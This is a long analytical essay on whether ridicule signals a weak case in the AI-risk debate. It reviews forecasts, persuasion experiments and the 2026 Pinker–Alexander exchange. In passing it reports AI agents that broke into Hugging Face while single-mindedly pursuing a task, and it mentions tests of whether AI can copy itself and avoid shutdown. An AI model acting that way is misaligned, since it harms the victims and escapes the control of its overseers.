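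The rule is also unfair to skeptics. Brooks's forecast runs until 2032 and LeCun's has no end date, so by 2026 events could have proved them wrong but not right. Marcus's forecast, by contrast, was easier to get right, because it is usually safe to predict that a dramatic invention won't arrive this year. People also remember forecasts that failed spectacularly, just as they remember ridiculed ideas that succeeded.

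Six forecasts can't show whether people who mock their opponents predict worse than others, because the only courteous forecaster on the list is Christiano, who did slightly worse than Yudkowsky. None of the six is about catastrophe. Musk and Hinton overestimated how fast AI would advance, and Brooks and LeCun underestimated it. Each man's error favored his own side of the argument, which is a better reason to be cautious about all four than anything they said about their opponents.

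### A courteous disagreement

If ridicule were the main thing keeping the camps apart, they should move closer when they argue politely and at length. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought the camps together in April and May 2023. The institute's March 2024 paper, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

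They recruited 22 people. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on the subject. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and debated online and in video calls, with help from moderators. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

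Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the researchers defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The concerned group's median was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 167 times at the end. Outside events explain part of the concerned group's shift. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

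Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so they had not simply misunderstood each other. They also agreed on a good deal. Both thought that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the skeptics and 88 percent for the concerned group. For a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the skeptics' median was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent.

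Much of the disagreement was about speed. The median skeptic expected AI to replace humans in 2450 as the main force shaping the future, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

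The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. The skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would change their minds more than theory would. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was arguably such a demonstration, and surveying the same people again would show how much it changed their views.

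The project shows that people can still disagree enormously about AI risk after weeks of civil, detailed discussion. A novice shouldn't assume that the camps would agree if they stopped insulting each other, or that a continuing quarrel means one side has no answer. But the researchers chose people who already disagreed strongly and had no comparison group that argued rudely, so the study can't show whether courtesy helped.

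Modest changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer.

### What study would settle the question

To test whether people with weak cases ridicule more, researchers would need to know who turned out to be right. They could take several hundred disputed forecasts about AI that come due within a year or two, and draw a random sample of people who had argued publicly on each side. They would then have to collect everything those people wrote about the forecasts before the deadlines, not just the posts that went viral.

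One group of raters would mark each piece of ridicule and each substantive reply. Separate specialists would judge the strength of each person's case from copies with names and jokes removed, so that reputation and tone couldn't influence them. After the deadlines, the researchers could calculate how much more often ridicule came from people with weak cases, and from people who were wrong. They could also check whether ridicule still predicted anything after accounting for whether the speaker had given a substantive reply.

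The study would have to be large to detect a small effect. If 40 percent of people with strong cases and 60 percent of people with weak ones use ridicule, about 100 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the true rates are 50 and 55 percent, the researchers would need nearly 1,600 in each group for the same chance. They should also compare each person's strong arguments with the same person's weak ones. Otherwise, a few people who often mock others and happen to be wrong could make ridicule look like a sign of error.

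## Evidence on what ridicule does to listeners and speakers

Ridicule could change what listeners believe and who is willing to speak, even if people with weak cases use it no more often than anyone else. Bender and Hanna hope that laughing at hype will stop the public from believing it. Others fear that ridicule makes novices reject claims that deserve consideration. Psychologists have tested parts of both ideas, but with claims about medicine, vaccines and conspiracies rather than AI.

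### Damage to the target

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, tested which criticisms of a scientist lower belief in what the scientist says. They gave 439 American students short scientific claims that were invented or unfamiliar, each attributed to a named "Dr." One was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Half of these claims came with a criticism of the study or of the scientist. The students rated each claim on a six-point scale, and the researchers compared their answers with the average rating of the same claim without any criticism. They then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from 39 states. Support for the claims fell by this many points:

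| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial interest in the result | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with very low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
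| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The first four criticisms did not differ reliably from each other, and the last two had no reliable effect. Participants doubted a claim because of money or dishonesty, but not because of poor schooling. They also treated a consulting fee as seriously as a missing control group, although a missing control group is a flaw and a fee is only a reason to suspect one.

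If people react the same way to AI, mocking Yudkowsky for lacking a degree will discredit his claims less than suggesting that warnings about AI are marketing. But the experiment's questionnaire stated each criticism as a fact, without mockery, and the scientists had no chance to reply.

Insults can reduce trust in a scientist without making people less willing to accept the scientist's claim. In an experiment with 1,246 German internet users, some participants saw anonymous comments under two scientists' posts that called one of them stupid or ugly, or asked which fake university had awarded the degree. Trust in the scientists fell from 3.65 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, but participants were no less willing to accept a claim by one of the scientists about carbon dioxide and nutrition. However, they read that claim later, in the questionnaire, so the experiment didn't test whether an insult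 directly beneath a claim makes people less willing to accept it.

Labels may have even less effect. Michael Wood tested the label "conspiracy theory" in two experiments, reported in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016). In the first, 150 people recruited online judged how likely various alleged plots were. Some participants saw the plots described as "conspiracy theories" and others as "ideas". In the second, 802 people read an invented news article that called claims about political corruption either "conspiracy theories" or "corruption allegations". The label made no detectable difference in either experiment, which surprised Wood. He suggested that films had made conspiracy theories seem glamorous, or that people now use the term for any speculation about politics.

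Two experiments by one researcher are not conclusive. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a systematic review, included only one attempt to reduce belief with such a label and could not calculate its effect size. "Doomer" might also work differently from "conspiracy theory", since it describes a person rather than a claim. Still, critics have little reason to expect the word alone to change anyone's mind.

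### Damage to the attacker

An attack can also lower the attacker's own standing. In *Hot topics in science communication*, König and Jucks (2019) showed people an online scientific debate in which one speaker, introduced to some viewers as a scientist and to others as a lobbyist, used either neutral or aggressive language. When he was aggressive, viewers trusted him less, found his information less credible and felt they had learned less from the debate. The aggression needn't be extreme. In their related experiment on health debates, the aggressive version included the phrase "really dumb methodological mistakes", while the neutral version mentioned only methodological mistakes.

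Viewers also trusted the lobbyist less than the scientist, but they did not find his information less credible. This seems to conflict with the strong effect of financial interests that Barnes and colleagues found. The difference may be because König and Jucks's viewers heard a debate, while Barnes's participants had little more than a one-sentence claim to judge. That would follow from Yudkowsky's principle that an argument screens off facts about the speaker, though neither experiment set out to test it.

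In *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, Schmid and Werner (2023) used four experiments with 3,226 American adults to examine whether aggressive speakers also fail to persuade. Participants read an exchange on a made-up social network in which one person spread misinformation and, in most versions, another person rebutted it. The misinformation was about a vaccine in three of the experiments and about genetically modified food in the fourth. The hostile versions of the comments added swear words, direct insults and capital letters.

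Readers consistently thought the hostile comments less competent, but hostility barely reduced their effect. In the third experiment, with 1,200 participants, people who read a polite rebuttal ended up 7.0 points more favorable to the vaccine on a 100-point scale than people who read no rebuttal, and those who read a hostile one ended up 5.5 points more favorable. Hostility reduced the rebuttal's effect slightly more in the first experiment, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The misinformation was also slightly less persuasive when its author was hostile.

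These results support part of Bender and Hanna's case, since a rude answer to a false claim did more good than no answer. But the hostile rebuttals contained the same counterarguments as the polite ones. No group read insults alone, so the experiments can't show that replying with only "lol" would have helped.

### Ridiculing believers

*Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (Orosz, Krekó and colleagues, 2016) tested ridicule more directly. The researchers played Hungarian internet users a recording of about four and a half minutes that blamed their country's troubles on a conspiracy of Jews, bankers and the European Union. Each then heard one of four other recordings: a factual rebuttal, a speech ridiculing people who believe such things, an appeal for empathy with the accused groups, or a weather forecast. The researchers analyzed answers from the 709 people who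 listened to the end.

Conspiracy beliefs fell slightly after both the rebuttal (by 0.13 standard deviations) and the ridicule (by 0.11), but not reliably after the appeal for empathy. Afterward, people who heard the rebuttal scored 0.27 standard deviations lower than those who heard the weather forecast. People who heard the ridicule scored 0.20 lower, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The difference between rebuttal and ridicule is too small to say that either works better.

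The speech that ridiculed believers compared them to people who think that lizard men rule the world, but it also pointed out logical flaws in the theory. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of ridicule without reasons. Orosz and colleagues measured beliefs only immediately afterward, so the small change may not have lasted.

In the 1940s, Stetson Kennedy supposedly stopped recruitment to the Ku Klux Klan within two weeks by revealing its silly passwords and handshakes. Kennedy was the main source for this famous story of successful ridicule, and later researchers found that he had embellished his part in it.

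Former believers give a less favorable account. *'I think youtube's turning me into a flat earther'*, a study of people who had left conspiracy communities, concludes that mockery is ineffective and may make believers defensive. People's memories are weak evidence of what changed their minds, and those who left may not be representative of those who stayed. Mockery could plausibly work better on bystanders, who can avoid being laughed at by not adopting the belief, than on people who already hold it and feel insulted.

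### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the target's standing is considered separately from the attacker's. The participants in Barnes's experiments had no attacker to distrust, so only the scientist could lose standing. König and Jucks measured the aggressive speaker's loss. Schmid and Werner found that hostile speakers seemed less competent but their arguments kept most of their effect. In a real quarrel these effects occur together, so a mocker benefits from whatever doubt the joke casts on the target, loses some trust and keeps most of the persuasive effect of any accompanying argument.

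A novice who watches such a quarrel may therefore think less of both people without changing their opinion of the claim much. Trainee teachers reacted similarly in a study where 222 of them read about two experts disagreeing over a vocabulary program. When the experts were uncivil, the teachers trusted both less but found the research no less useful for the classroom.

None of these experiments compares all four combinations of ridicule and argument, the comparison a novice would most like to see. The present evidence suggests that a joke without an argument is fairly unlikely to make people abandon a sound belief. An accusation about money or dishonesty is more dangerous, because it moved belief as much as a real flaw in the research did, and a novice should check whether it is true before acting on it.

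### What people say they rely on

People may not know what sways them. Johnson (2022), in *An Audience-Centered Analysis of Cues to Which Group of Disputing Scientists*, asked 534 Americans about 22 cues that could help a layperson choose between two disagreeing groups of scientists. Each participant first read about a dispute over dark matter, dietary salt or nanotechnology, then rated every cue on five scales, including its reliability, how often their news sources mentioned it, and whether an average American could use it. They also picked the three best and three worst cues.

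People rated scientists' experience and advanced degrees in a relevant field as the best cues overall. They also rated signs of good research highly, such as control groups and results that independent scientists had replicated. They rated scientists' potential to profit commercially, their nationality and their similarity to the person judging among the worst cues.

The low rating for business interests is surprising, because Barnes and colleagues found that a financial interest was among the most damaging things participants could learn. Johnson suggests that people may have assumed both sides had interests at stake, so the cue wouldn't help them choose. People called degrees a good cue, by contrast, but a degree from a bad university did not lower belief in a claim. The two studies asked about somewhat different things, though; one asked about a degree in the right subject and the other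 about the quality of the university. Johnson also reports that, for eight of the cues, the survey's ranking agreed fairly well with their influence in separate experiments (a correlation of 0.71).

The list contains no cue about how scientists treat their opponents. Johnson left out reactions to challenges and honesty about the other side's claims because he was studying large groups of scientists and considered these traits of individuals. The closest item, whether scientists tend to be cautious or extreme in their work, was neither among the best cues nor among the worst. The survey therefore doesn't show whether Americans would use Anderson's test of responsiveness or count ridicule against a speaker.

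Johnson's participants were also mostly women (74 percent) and better educated than the country as a whole. His main results exclude people who gave a cue the same score on all five scales more than five times, since they may not have been paying attention. That left 346 participants.

### "Jeer pressure"

Ridicule also affects onlookers who aren't trying to decide who is right. In *Jeer Pressure* (2000), the psychologists Leslie Janes and James Olson showed students a video in which somebody made jokes at another person's expense, at his own expense, or at nobody's. The students then rated how funny some cartoons were, after seeing what were supposedly their peers' ratings. Those who had watched another person being ridiculed gave ratings closer to those of their supposed peers. They also seemed more afraid of failing. Watching a man make fun of himself did not have this effect, so laughter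 alone can't explain it. In a second experiment, students who had watched somebody else being ridiculed were quicker to recognize words connected with rejection.

Nobody had threatened these students, and they had no reason to expect ridicule themselves. An AI researcher who sees thousands of people laugh at Coxon has more reason to be careful. But the students were making trivial judgments minutes after watching a video. A scientist with a considered opinion and a secure job may be much harder to intimidate, and the experiments can't show how long the pressure lasts.

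### Researchers who keep quiet

Few AI researchers seem to have said that fear of mockery kept them silent. This is partly to be expected, because people who are still silent don't explain why. Most of the available evidence is indirect or concerns other fears.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to its introduction, it could be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to help. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told The New York Times that many people in the field had expressed such worries only in private. His account is second-hand, and as a proponent he had an interest in showing that his side was larger than it looked. His account also leaves unclear whether those people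 feared ridicule, their employers or something else.

Critics inside groups that worry about catastrophe describe similar pressure from those groups. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked at institutes that study existential risk, published a paper criticizing the field's methods. Cremer later wrote that they had lost sleep, friends and collaborators over it, and that colleagues had disagreed about whether they should publish and whether funders would punish them. In January 2023, a group of effective altruists published a long critique of their own movement under a pseudonym to protect their careers. They complained, among other things, that the movement treated the importance of AI risk as an orthodoxy. These are the clearer first-hand accounts, but they are mainly about money and friendship rather than mockery, and these critics published despite the pressure.

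Laughter at public events is easier to document. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, describes asking at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why activists who fear extinction have so little to do with those who protest against data centers. The audience laughed. The laughter didn't silence Wennerberg, who went on to write an essay about the subject, but it may have discouraged someone else in the room with a similar question.

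His essay also raises the possibility that people change how they speak instead of falling silent. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI disaster disrupting ordinary life within a year at perhaps 20 percent, and Wennerberg complains that he surrounded this warning with dry qualifications. Wennerberg attributes the tone to a community that prizes measured thought, though fear of ridicule or honest uncertainty could also produce it. He finds that such calm makes it harder for the public to believe that the researchers mean what they say.

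Research on other scientists gives only a rough idea of how common self-censorship might be. Some scientists censor themselves after online abuse, but that abuse can include threats of violence, which are much worse than being called a doomer. Blümel and Brandt's *Patterns of attacks against scholars in Germany* draws on a survey of 2,600 researchers, most of whom had not experienced severe attacks. Researchers in certain fields may face a higher risk, and controversial topics make attacks more likely. If attacks silence people, they would mainly silence them on the disputed questions where novices most need to know what experts think.

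### A distorted count

Silence matters to a novice who follows Goldman in treating agreement among independent experts as evidence. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 experts believe AI poses a serious risk and 700 don't. If half of each group speaks in public, a novice hears from 150 proponents and 350 skeptics, and correctly concludes that 30 percent of experts are worried. If ridicule reduces the share of proponents who speak to 20 percent, the novice hears from only 60 of them and puts the figure at about 15 percent. In general,

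apparent odds = true odds × (share of proponents who speak / share of skeptics who speak).

Here the true odds are 3:7 and the ratio of the shares is 0.2/0.5, so multiplying them gives apparent odds of 6:35. The same formula applies to a company or community where most people are proponents and the skeptics keep quiet. If both sides lose speakers at the same rate, the proportions stay correct. People who conform, as Janes and Olson's students did, distort the count more than people who say nothing, because they lower one side's count and raise the other's.

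The calculation depends on speaking rates that nobody knows. The best general evidence suggests the effect is small. In 2018 Jörg Matthes and colleagues combined 66 studies of whether people hide political opinions they think are unpopular. They found a correlation of only about 0.10 between how much support people thought they had and their willingness to speak. This is roughly what we would see if 45 percent of people who feel outnumbered spoke up, compared with 55 percent of those who feel supported. At these rates, the novice in the example would estimate that 26 percent of experts are worried, when the true share is 30 percent. But most of the studies asked ordinary citizens about politics, not researchers whose colleagues and employers were watching.

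A novice can avoid some of the problem by relying more on anonymous surveys than on public statements. The researchers who answered Katja Grace and colleagues' survey did not have to defend their numbers publicly, so their answers are better evidence of private opinion than a count of signatures on open letters. However, only about 15 percent of the people invited took part, and the survey can't show what the rest would have said.

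## Ridicule and replies in the Pinker–Alexander exchange of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander each thought the other had treated him or his side unfairly, and each answered at length despite the ridicule. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, is a skeptic who doubted stories of AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, is a proponent who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Neither builds AI systems, so their credentials don't help a novice much in choosing between them. A novice can instead look at the exchange itself, which contains reasons, forecasts and some concessions as well as insults and jokes.

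### From the first posts to the November essay

The exchange began with posts that Pinker wrote or shared on social media. On 20 September, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should now defend his position against someone who would push back. He offered to debate anywhere, at any time. Shapira gives the stakes as $5,000 against $1,000 in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

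In another post that day, Alexander said he objected to Pinker claiming, or boosting other people's claims, that proponents fear AI only because they are male, that nobody should trust people with "unconventional lifestyles", and that the public should laugh them out of the room. This is an angry opponent's summary, and it remains an accusation until the reader has checked it against the posts.

Pinker (2026) declined the debate on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that formal debates reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward "zingers and gotchas", and depend on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one, which Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. He liked the idea of a bet but thought it should be on a verifiable prediction rather than on who persuades an audience. He apologized for any offense, praised Alexander's brilliance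 and integrity, and said he had never called Alexander names. But he stood by the word "preposterous" for most doom scenarios and listed four arguments against them.

Alexander replied on 6 October. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said that had not been his purpose. He said he had proposed one because California law forbids him to challenge Pinker to a duel. He called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable and imagined reading it aloud to him on stage, asking "Really? Really?" after each sentence and watching him squirm. He promised to answer the four arguments before attacking Pinker's honor, and began with a long answer to the first.

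On 23 November, Pinker (2026) answered with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay that takes most of an hour to read. Its title comes from Tom Lehrer's cheerful song about nuclear war, and its first part is headed "Really? Really?" The essay opens with the passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI kills almost everyone.

### Separating arguments from insults

A novice who reads all this from start to finish may remember the duel better than anything else. It helps to work through the exchange in a fixed order:

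1. Cross out the insults and labels, and the compliments too.
2. Write down each remaining argument in a sentence that its author would accept.
3. Find the other man's reply. Mark the argument as answered, answered in a weaker form (if the reply deals only with an easier version of it) or ignored.
4. Check whether the next round meets that reply. Repeating the original claim without meeting it is what Anderson calls dialogic irrationality.
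5. Note anything that either man concedes.
6. Look up dated forecasts in the original.

Removing the insults cuts the references to a duel and to squirming from Alexander's letter, and the words "preposterous" and "doomerism" from Pinker's. The compliments should go too, because they contain no more information about AI than the insults do. But they make it unlikely that the two are quarreling because Pinker thinks Alexander is a fool. In *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced*, Pinker (2021) ranked a typical Alexander essay above 99 percent of the opinion pieces in the mainstream press.

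Some remarks contain both an insult and an argument. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, Pinker wrote that stories of AI takeover project the psychology of dominant males onto intelligence. The claim of projection is a guess at why other people are wrong, much like what C. S. Lewis called Bulverism. The argument that a system can be very intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone doesn't depend on that guess.

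### Is intelligence one quantity?

In the first of his letter's four arguments, Pinker says doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and smart humans to AI, and finally to a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He had argued about this with Scott Aaronson in 2022.

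Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that he needs no stricter sense. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats and non-human primates. He also cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' test scores.

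He then cites a mock proof, published in 2017 by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, that no machine could ever be larger than a human. It parodied the claim that intelligence has too many dimensions for anyone to say that a machine has more of it. In the mock proof, "large" has no clear meaning because a snake may be many feet long but only a few inches tall, even though a cruise ship is obviously larger than a person.

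This ridicule is also a substantive reply. It applies Pinker's reasoning to a case where the conclusion is obviously false, so readers can follow it without knowing anything about AI. It shows that a quality can have several dimensions and still allow some clear comparisons, but not that future AI will exceed people as clearly as a cruise ship does.

Pinker had already given a partial answer to the point about *g* in 2022, comparing *g* to horsepower, a meaningful measure that doesn't explain how a car moves. Both men can be right, since a car with more horsepower is usually faster even if the measure doesn't explain how the engine works.

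Pinker's objection about omniscience doesn't apply to Alexander's argument, which requires only systems that are better than people, not systems that know everything. Alexander accepts that today's AI is much better at some things than others, but expects even its weakest abilities to overtake people's if progress continues. Pinker's point about experiments is stronger, and Alexander's evidence about test scores doesn't answer it. An AI that has read everything about a virus would still have to wait for cells to grow in a laboratory. That could slow it down a great deal, although some kinds of harm require no new science. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face using knowledge of computers that people already had.

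The hardest question is where progress will stop. Alexander expects it to level off eventually, but sees no good argument for putting the limit at any particular point, such as just below human ability. That is fair, but we also don't know whether the limit is far above human ability, so his conclusion that AI will greatly surpass us relies on the trend continuing. After the past seven years that is a reasonable bet, but a novice can't judge how long the trend will hold.

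### Would AI want power?

Pinker also argues in his letter that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of The Decoder's report on the letter. His targets include the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because somebody told it to make as many as possible.

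Proponents' standard reply is instrumental convergence. Money, computers and energy help with almost any goal, and a system can't achieve its goal if it is switched off. An AI might therefore seek power without valuing it for its own sake. Several commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complained that Pinker had argued about AI for years without addressing this. One recalled that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had explained it to Pinker on a podcast. This counts slightly against Alexander too, because it means Pinker had already defended his views in public against a well-informed opponent.

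In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker answers instrumental convergence by arguing that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence. A system that wanted to make paperclips but also cared about obeying its owners and not hurting people would have reasons not to seize a power station to make more of them. This is a stronger answer than "AI won't have a lust for power", which would be a weak one.

The disagreement is then about whether training reliably produces systems that balance goals in this way, which takes technical knowledge to judge. The July attack is relevant evidence. In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Jesse Singal treats it as a lower-stakes version of the paperclip story, because the agents pursued a task so single-mindedly that they broke the law. Pinker could answer that the agents were badly supervised tools and that better engineering would have prevented the attack.

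### A chain of assumptions

Pinker also criticized people who fear AI in a 2023 email exchange, which Hanania published in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprinted the harshest part with approval. In that part, Pinker says that these people begin with a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another, so that their ignorance grows with each step. He also says that their community has "jumped the shark" (passed the point of absurdity), and blames its bad habits on its pride in "raw brainpower".

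The argument about the chain is a good one, and we can test part of it with simple arithmetic. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, each with a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. If each step has only a 30 percent chance, the chance of all five falls to 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. A chain of uncertain steps can therefore leave a large risk or a negligible one, depending on the numbers. If there are two independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 17 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening is about 31 percent.

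In June 2026, Alexander estimated a 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction. He can accept everything Pinker says about multiplying uncertainties and still arrive at that figure. For the argument to count strongly against him, Pinker would have to say which step is weak and why.

### What each man conceded

Pinker admitted in his letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly. The admission about recklessness weakens an argument he made in *Enlightenment Now*, where he mocked the idea that people could be brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. That combination is easier to believe if companies are reckless.

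Pinker also takes some dangers seriously, including bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. He wants careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control. He and Alexander are closer on policy than the talk of a duel suggests. Alexander wants better safety research too, but he also wants an international agreement to slow AI down.

Alexander's concessions weakened his position less. He agreed with Pinker about live debates and accepted that progress will level off eventually and that current systems have weak spots. But he also lowered his estimate of the risk from about one in three in a 2023 post to one in five in 2026, which is closer to Pinker's view. Pinker's November essay presents the two numbers as the ends of a range, but they are better understood as an older estimate and a newer one.

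A novice can learn more from a concession than from an insult, because concessions are awkward to make. Pinker gained nothing in the argument by admitting that he had underestimated language models, so he probably meant it.

The table scores the main points from the September and October letters, and each row ends with what would settle or advance the point.

| Claim | Reply | Mark | What is still needed |
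|---|---|---|---|
| Pinker: intelligence is not a single quantity | Alexander: test scores rise together, and "larger" has the same problem | Answered | A reason why uneven abilities would keep AI harmless |
| Pinker: superintelligence would have to know everything | Alexander: it only has to be better than people | Answered | An objection to the more modest claim |
| Pinker: knowledge requires observation and experiment | Alexander: bigger models keep getting better | Not met by this reply | An estimate of how much AI could do without new experiments |
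| Pinker: intelligence does not include a wish to dominate | Russell and others, before 2026: power helps with almost any goal | Answered | Evidence on whether trained systems balance their goals |
| Alexander: Pinker insulted proponents or spread insults | Pinker: he never called Alexander names | Answered in a weaker form | The posts themselves |
| Alexander: Pinker kept underestimating AI | Pinker: he did underestimate language models | Largely conceded | The exact wording of the old forecasts |
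| Pinker: live debates are a poor way to find the truth | Alexander: agreed | Conceded | Nothing |

Pinker's denial that he insulted anyone gets a lower mark because he answered a narrower charge than the one Alexander made. Alexander had complained about attacks on proponents as a group, including ones Pinker only passed on. Someone can truthfully say "I never called you paranoid" after sharing a post that calls a whole group paranoid.

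### The forecasts of 2019, 2022 and 2023

Alexander says that at each stage Pinker thought it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. He supports this with three examples, some stronger than others.

The earliest remark dates from 2019, around the release of GPT-2. It would count as a failed forecast only if it ruled out something that later happened, and Alexander's description alone is not enough to tell whether it did. A person might doubt that larger language models lead to human-level intelligence without predicting that GPT-3 would be no better than GPT-2.

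The 2022 example is much clearer. Gary Marcus had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at simple problems, such as counting the trophies on a table after somebody puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and he says Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. Aaronson broadly supports this account in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, where he recalls that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

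GPT-4 could add the trophies, so Alexander was right and Pinker was wrong. Anyone can confirm this by typing the question into a current chatbot. Alexander also says that an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. OpenAI made that claim itself, and it is much harder to check.

Pinker's 2022 essay was also more careful than a bare guess about trophies. He separated the question of whether language models work like human minds from that of whether larger ones would be more useful. Better arithmetic is weak evidence about how minds work. He also admitted, four years before his letter to Alexander, that his intuitions about what these networks could do had been wrong, but he denied that this put them on a path to omniscience.

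According to Alexander, Pinker pointed out in 2023 that AI couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." ChatGPT did make this mistake. Pinker told the Harvard Gazette that February that he had asked it about a woman called Mabel who was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., and it had answered that it had no information about noon. Current systems handle such questions easily.

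Whether AI has since improved exponentially depends on the measure. METR's task lengths have grown exponentially, doubling every few months. Alexander's letter relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, which is close to a straight line. But a straight line on this index needn't mean steady growth in what AI can do, because the size of a point depends on how Epoch built the scale. Pinker was wrong if he meant that progress would be slow, but his literal claim is harder to judge.

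Of the three forecasts, one was wrong, one was right or wrong depending on the measure, and one can't be judged without its original wording. This record is a good reason to give little weight to Pinker's unsupported claims about how fast AI will improve, and some extra weight to Alexander's. It is weaker evidence about whom to trust on catastrophe, because none of the forecasts concerned it.

Pinker also made a mistake in describing his opponent's forecast. In November he wrote that Alexander had given no dates for extinction, but that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the "modal (most likely) year" for *AI 2027*'s authors. That was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though a reader would naturally take it as their most likely year for the end of humanity. The passage that Pinker quotes at the top of his own essay puts the killing in mid-2030. He did fairly report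 that the authors' median estimates were later than 2027.

### Judging the mockery by one standard

The test for Pinker's and Alexander's jokes, as for Andreessen's toaster comparison, is whether a claim remains without the joke and whether that claim responds to anything the opponent said.

The duel, obviously a joke and quite a funny one, fails this test because it contains no claim about AI. The charge of dishonor at least contains a claim about how Pinker argues. By Anderson's criterion of honesty, it would matter if Alexander could support it with a fair selection of Pinker's posts. But he has said he wants to watch Pinker squirm, which gives him a motive to choose the worst ones. A novice should read the posts around the ones he chooses and count how many are abusive.

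Alexander had once given better advice in an essay excerpted in the quotation collection *Steven Pinker*. He made fun of people who said they had lost all respect for Pinker because of what he wrote about AI, and told them to treat Pinker as "a black box" that produces ideas and arguments for others to evaluate. By that standard, Pinker's honor is irrelevant. Alexander might reply that he is objecting to how Pinker treats people, which is separate from whether Pinker's ideas are worth reading. That would be consistent, but it would give nobody a reason to reject Pinker's four arguments.

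Pinker's use of "preposterous" is better because he gives reasons for it. However, the first scenario he names is the paperclip maximizer, which philosophers invented to show that an intelligent system could have a trivial goal, rather than to predict what will happen. His target in November, *AI 2027*, was fairer because it is an actual scenario with steps and dates, and Alexander helped write it.

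Pinker also distinguishes between attacking an idea and attacking a person, and says that Alexander has taken criticism of ideas personally. In his own 2023 paragraph, however, Pinker attacked people, claiming that a group has bad habits because it is proud of its intelligence. He didn't name Alexander, but Alexander belongs to that group, so it isn't surprising that he felt insulted.

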